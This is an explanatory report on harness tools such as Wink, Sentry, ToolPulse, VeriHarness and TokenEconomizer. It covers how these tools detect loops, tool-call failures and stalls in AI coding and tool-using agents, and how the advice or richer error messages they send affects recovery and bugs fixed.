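To measure recovery, another model judged 10,554 runs in which Wink had intervened. It read each run up to and including Wink's advice, plus the next 15 steps. A run counted as recovered if the fault had stopped and the agent was clearly making progress. For example, when an agent kept rereading an unchanged file, Wink advised it to use the copy already in its context, and the agent had recovered if it did not read the file again.

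| Fault | Recovered, runs with one intervention | Recovered, runs with several |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | 94% of 963 | 74% of 2,414 |
| Tool-call failures | 92% of 2,604 | 88% of 1,531 |
| Departures from instructions | 88% of 1,627 | 79% of 1,415 |
| All | 91% of 5,194 | 79% of 5,360 |

The 91% overstates Wink's effectiveness because Wink intervenes again only if it detects another fault. Runs with a single intervention are therefore mostly those in which the first advice worked or the agent recovered by itself. The recovery rate was 85% across all runs and 80% for loops. About 71% of looping runs had several interventions, compared with 37% of runs with tool-call failures.

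A separate experiment gives a better idea of the effect. In some live runs, Nanda and colleagues used only the detector and gave the agent no advice. The detector found a fault in 18.6% of its checks in these runs, compared with 15.1% in runs where the agent also got advice, a reduction of about a fifth. This is much smaller than 91%, though it may understate how well the advice works because the first fault in a run always comes before any advice.

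The live trial lasted 15 days, with Wink on for half of the traffic. With Wink, 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% without it. Sessions with Wink used 5.3% fewer tokens, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. These averages include the many sessions in which Wink found nothing wrong, so the effect on the faulty sessions was presumably larger. The trial did not measure whether the agents completed more tasks.

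Four members of the team also read a sample of runs that had not recovered. In 37% of these, the agent had ignored the advice, and in 22% it had ended the task too early.

### Recovery without help

Some of the agents that recovered after advice would have done so anyway. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in web and desktop tasks where nobody intervened. The agents resolved 725 of them (52%), typically within two or three steps. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 46% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 66%. These were errors of all kinds, in tasks such as web browsing and editing documents and spreadsheets. But if coding agents are at all similar, the recovery rate after advice needs to be compared with the rate for agents that got none.

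Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Sentry*. Sentry, like Wink, watches a run and gives advice when the agent repeats itself, stalls or reasons without support from its observations. At 200 points where Sentry was about to give advice, they copied the run and continued it both with and without the advice. The agent overcame the problem 60.5% of the time with advice and 33.5% without. Its final score was higher with advice in 74 pairs, equal in 101 and lower in 25.

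The advice therefore helped, but the number of agents that recovered without it was more than half the number that recovered with it. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was used both as the agent and to judge recoveries. Human annotators agreed with 82% of its recovery judgments.

Ji and colleagues also built their own version of Wink and tested it on 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench Lite. It solved 18% of them, compared with 20% for the agent alone and 30% for Sentry. In this version the small model was both agent and adviser, so the result is weak evidence of how well Wink works as Meta runs it.

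### Changing course without fixing more bugs

ToolPulse is a similar system that detects repetition with fixed rules. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) tested it on 90 bug-fix tasks in Python, C++ and Java, using three models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3-Coder-Plus and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B. Each model attempted every task once without help and once with each of four kinds of message, for a total of 1,350 runs.

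Three of the rules check whether the agent keeps using a strategy without success. For each alert, another model, Kimi-K3, judged whether the agent was stuck and whether it made a substantial change within the next three steps.

| Pattern that sets off the alert | Alerts | Valid alerts | Agent changed course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very similar behaviour over three successive stretches of the run | 1,841 | 1,134 | 699 (61.6%) |
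| The same sequence of action types three times in a row | 48 | 29 | 19 (65.5%) |
| The same error twice, with no change to the program or machine in between | 154 | 110 | 100 (90.9%) |

An expert checked 100 of the judgments and agreed with 87% of them on whether the alert was valid and 98% on how the agent responded. The percentages do not show how much the reminders contributed, because the rate at which agents without reminders change course within three steps is missing.

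Exact repeats were harder to stop. A fourth rule sent an alert after the agent made three identical calls in a row, which happened 164 times in only 34 runs. The agent moved on immediately after 80 of these alerts, but in 60 of those 80 cases it later started another series of identical calls in the same task.

The four kinds of message differed in how much information they gave the agent. The shortest only stated what the agent had been doing, for example that it had called a tool three times with the same inputs. The second added fixed advice, such as to revise the strategy if progress was poor. The third put the short notice and the tool's output into JSON, a format with labelled fields. For the fourth, a small, fast model read the agent's recent steps and recommended a next action.

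| Message | Changed course, all valid alerts | Similar behaviour | Repeated error | Bugs fixed, out of 270 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 101 |
| Short notice | 67.8% | 69.8% | 87.0% | 105 |
| Notice and fixed advice | 59.2% | 59.3% | 91.7% | 104 |
| Notice in JSON | 52.6% | 62.0% | 96.3% | 99 |
| Advice from another model | 56.1% | 60.0% | 88.9% | 103 |

The short notice did best overall, partly because its runs had fewer alerts for exact repeats, which agents rarely recovered from permanently. There were 16 such alerts with the short notice and 68 with the JSON notice. Excluding them, the rates of lasting recovery were 71% with the short notice and 67% with the JSON notice.

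None of the messages changed the number of bugs fixed by much. With the short notice, the agents fixed 15 bugs they had not fixed without help, but failed to fix 11 that they had fixed without help. Each combination of model, task and message had only one run, so the net gain of four could easily be due to chance. The most common alert never went off in about half of the runs with ToolPulse, which also limits how much the reminders could achieve.

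Most of the bugs may also have gone unfixed for reasons other than repetition. DeepSeek-V4-Pro set off the alert for similar behaviour nearly twice as often per step as Qwen3.6-27B, yet it fixed slightly more bugs without help, 38 of 90 against 35. An agent that stops rerunning a useless search still has to find the faulty line. Similarly, Duan and colleagues found that in web and desktop tasks, agents that resolved all their errors completed 60% of the tasks, but those that resolved only some completed 18%, no better than the 21% for agents that resolved none.

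### A reminder that delayed the right repair

Before the main experiment, Yang and colleagues ran a pilot with 30 of the Python tasks. After failed calls, the harness sent the agent a reminder to "think through what caused the error". In one task, the agent needed pytest, a program for running Python tests, which was not installed. Without the reminders, the agent installed it. With them, it first tried to write code that didn't need pytest, and went back to installing it only after several more failures.

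This is a single pair of runs, so the difference may be due to chance. But the reminder came when the error message already made the right response obvious, and asking the agent to reconsider could only distract it from that response.

Other results from the pilot also suggested waiting before sending a reminder. Without reminders, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made two identical calls in a row three times, and each time it moved on by itself. For the main experiment, Yang and colleagues therefore waited for a third identical call. They also stopped responding to single errors and sent a reminder only when an error recurred and the agent had changed nothing in between.

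Even a repeated error does not reliably indicate that a run is failing. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 runs of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, a newer model than those in Meta's comparison. The same error appeared more than once in 9 of the 10 failed runs, but also in 36 of the 50 successful ones. Many of these repeats were probably harmless, for instance when the agent reran a failing test after each attempt to fix the code. A harness that interrupted every run with a repeated error would mostly interrupt runs that were going to succeed.

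### Error messages that list the alternatives

In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) changed the error message itself. Their system, VeriHarness, had two models from 2024 play 50 small text adventures, each with three rooms, four objects and a two-step goal. The model writes a plan of up to four commands, and the harness runs it from the start of the game. If a command is impossible, the harness rejects the plan and the model can write another, up to four plans in all.

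In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The bare error message, which numbered commands from 0, was "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state." The fullest message gave the failed command, its position and a list of up to 12 commands that the game would accept at that point, including `take spork from type 4 chest`. The model put that command in its next plan and won.

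| Message after a rejected plan | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare error | 14 | 8 |
| Position and rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| Position, rejected command and allowed commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same three items in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

The list of allowed commands accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Including the position and the rejected command helped little, which is unsurprising because the bare message already gave the position and the model could always see its rejected plan. The models won no more games with labelled fields than with prose, though they needed slightly fewer attempts.

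Extra attempts didn't make up for the missing list. Ray and Goyal raised the limit from four plans to eight in 15 of the games. With the bare message, Qwen still won 4 games and Llama still won 2. With the full message, Qwen went from 11 wins to 12 and Llama from 9 to 11.

These results measure repeated failure, which doesn't necessarily mean repeating the same plan. With the bare message, Qwen ended 35 of the 50 games on an impossible command, but Ray and Goyal do not report in how many of those games the command had failed before. A model that doesn't know which commands the game accepts may be guessing a new one each time, which isn't perseveration.

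The list also revealed much of the answer, because in a game this small the winning command will often be among the 12, already in the wording the game requires. Programming tools can seldom list every valid next step, although some do suggest one, as the psycopg2 error does. Ray and Goyal also tried 15 short Python problems, but Qwen's first answer passed the one visible test every time, so there was never an error message to improve. Only the hidden tests could detect that one of those answers was wrong.

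### Whether the agents lacked information

ToolPulse and VeriHarness suggest that agents can often stop repeating themselves when told to, but need information to find something that works. The two studies are too different to establish this by comparison. ToolPulse tested recent models on real bugs, while VeriHarness tested much weaker models on toy games. A list of allowed moves nearly solves a two-step game, but the equivalent for a bug would be the repair itself. ToolPulse's small gains may only mean that the remaining bugs were too hard for the models.

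In ToolPulse, agents given a specific next step by another model fixed no more bugs than agents given the short notice. This seems to count against the idea, but the adviser was given only the task, the alert and the last few steps. It could suggest what to do, and add hardly any facts that the agent lacked. If it made the same misdiagnosis as the agent, as in the run where Gemini mistook a missing program for a missing permission, its advice would have been useless.

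In the calendar test, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro could see every alternative tool, a standing instruction to switch after a failure stopped it from missing the working group. On the bug-fix tasks, reminders barely changed the number of bugs the same model fixed, from 38 without help to between 38 and 40 with it. This fits the idea, though the standing instruction spelled out a whole policy in advance and the reminders did not.

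Better evidence comes from studies that changed the information given to the agent and kept the model and tasks the same. Sentry stores a short lesson each time an agent recovers, and adds the relevant lessons to its advice when a similar failure occurs. On new tasks in a simulated online shop, agents scored 0.25 on average with advice alone and 0.36 when the advice included stored lessons. The score was lower, at 0.30, when all the lessons stayed in the agent's context throughout the run instead of being added after a similar failure.

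Li and colleagues tested the two kinds of help separately on stronger models, running each of 277 programming tasks three times. In one version, TokenEconomizer intervened when errors kept recurring and a judging model also classified the agent as stuck. It first prompted the agent to try a different approach, then ended the run if the loop continued. In the other version, it gathered short facts about the code repository from earlier tasks and gave them to the agent at the start.

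| Model and help | Tasks solved | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, none | 74.7% | – |
| Sonnet 5, redirects | 76.2% | −7.1% |
| Sonnet 5, facts | 77.3% | −11.8% |
| Opus 4.8, none | 74.0% | – |
| Opus 4.8, redirects | 72.6% | −5.4% |
| Opus 4.8, facts | 74.2% | −14.3% |

Facts did better than redirects for both models, but only by one or two points in tasks solved, and results varied by about a point between repetitions. The facts also arrive before anything has gone wrong, so they may prevent failures more than they help an agent get out of a loop. Both models already solved about three quarters of the tasks, which left much less room for improvement than in the text adventures.

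A redirect can still be enough. In one run with the full system, Opus 4.8 had edited the same file 11 times without running a test, though it had everything it needed to check its work. TokenEconomizer flagged this and suggested rereading the failing test's expected behavior. The agent then ran the tests, which passed, and finished after 31 turns, compared with 42 in a run without the system.

In another task, on the mathematics library SymPy, a plain fact helped the agent. Without help, the agent tried to run the tests with pytest, which was not installed, and found SymPy's own test runner on its third attempt. When its prompt mentioned that runner, the agent used it immediately. Such facts must be correct, however. In a different series of SymPy tasks, TokenEconomizer recorded pytest as the standard way to run the tests because agents had tried it so often. It passed this advice to the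 next agent, which tried pytest and got the same error as all the others. TokenEconomizer then dropped the advice.
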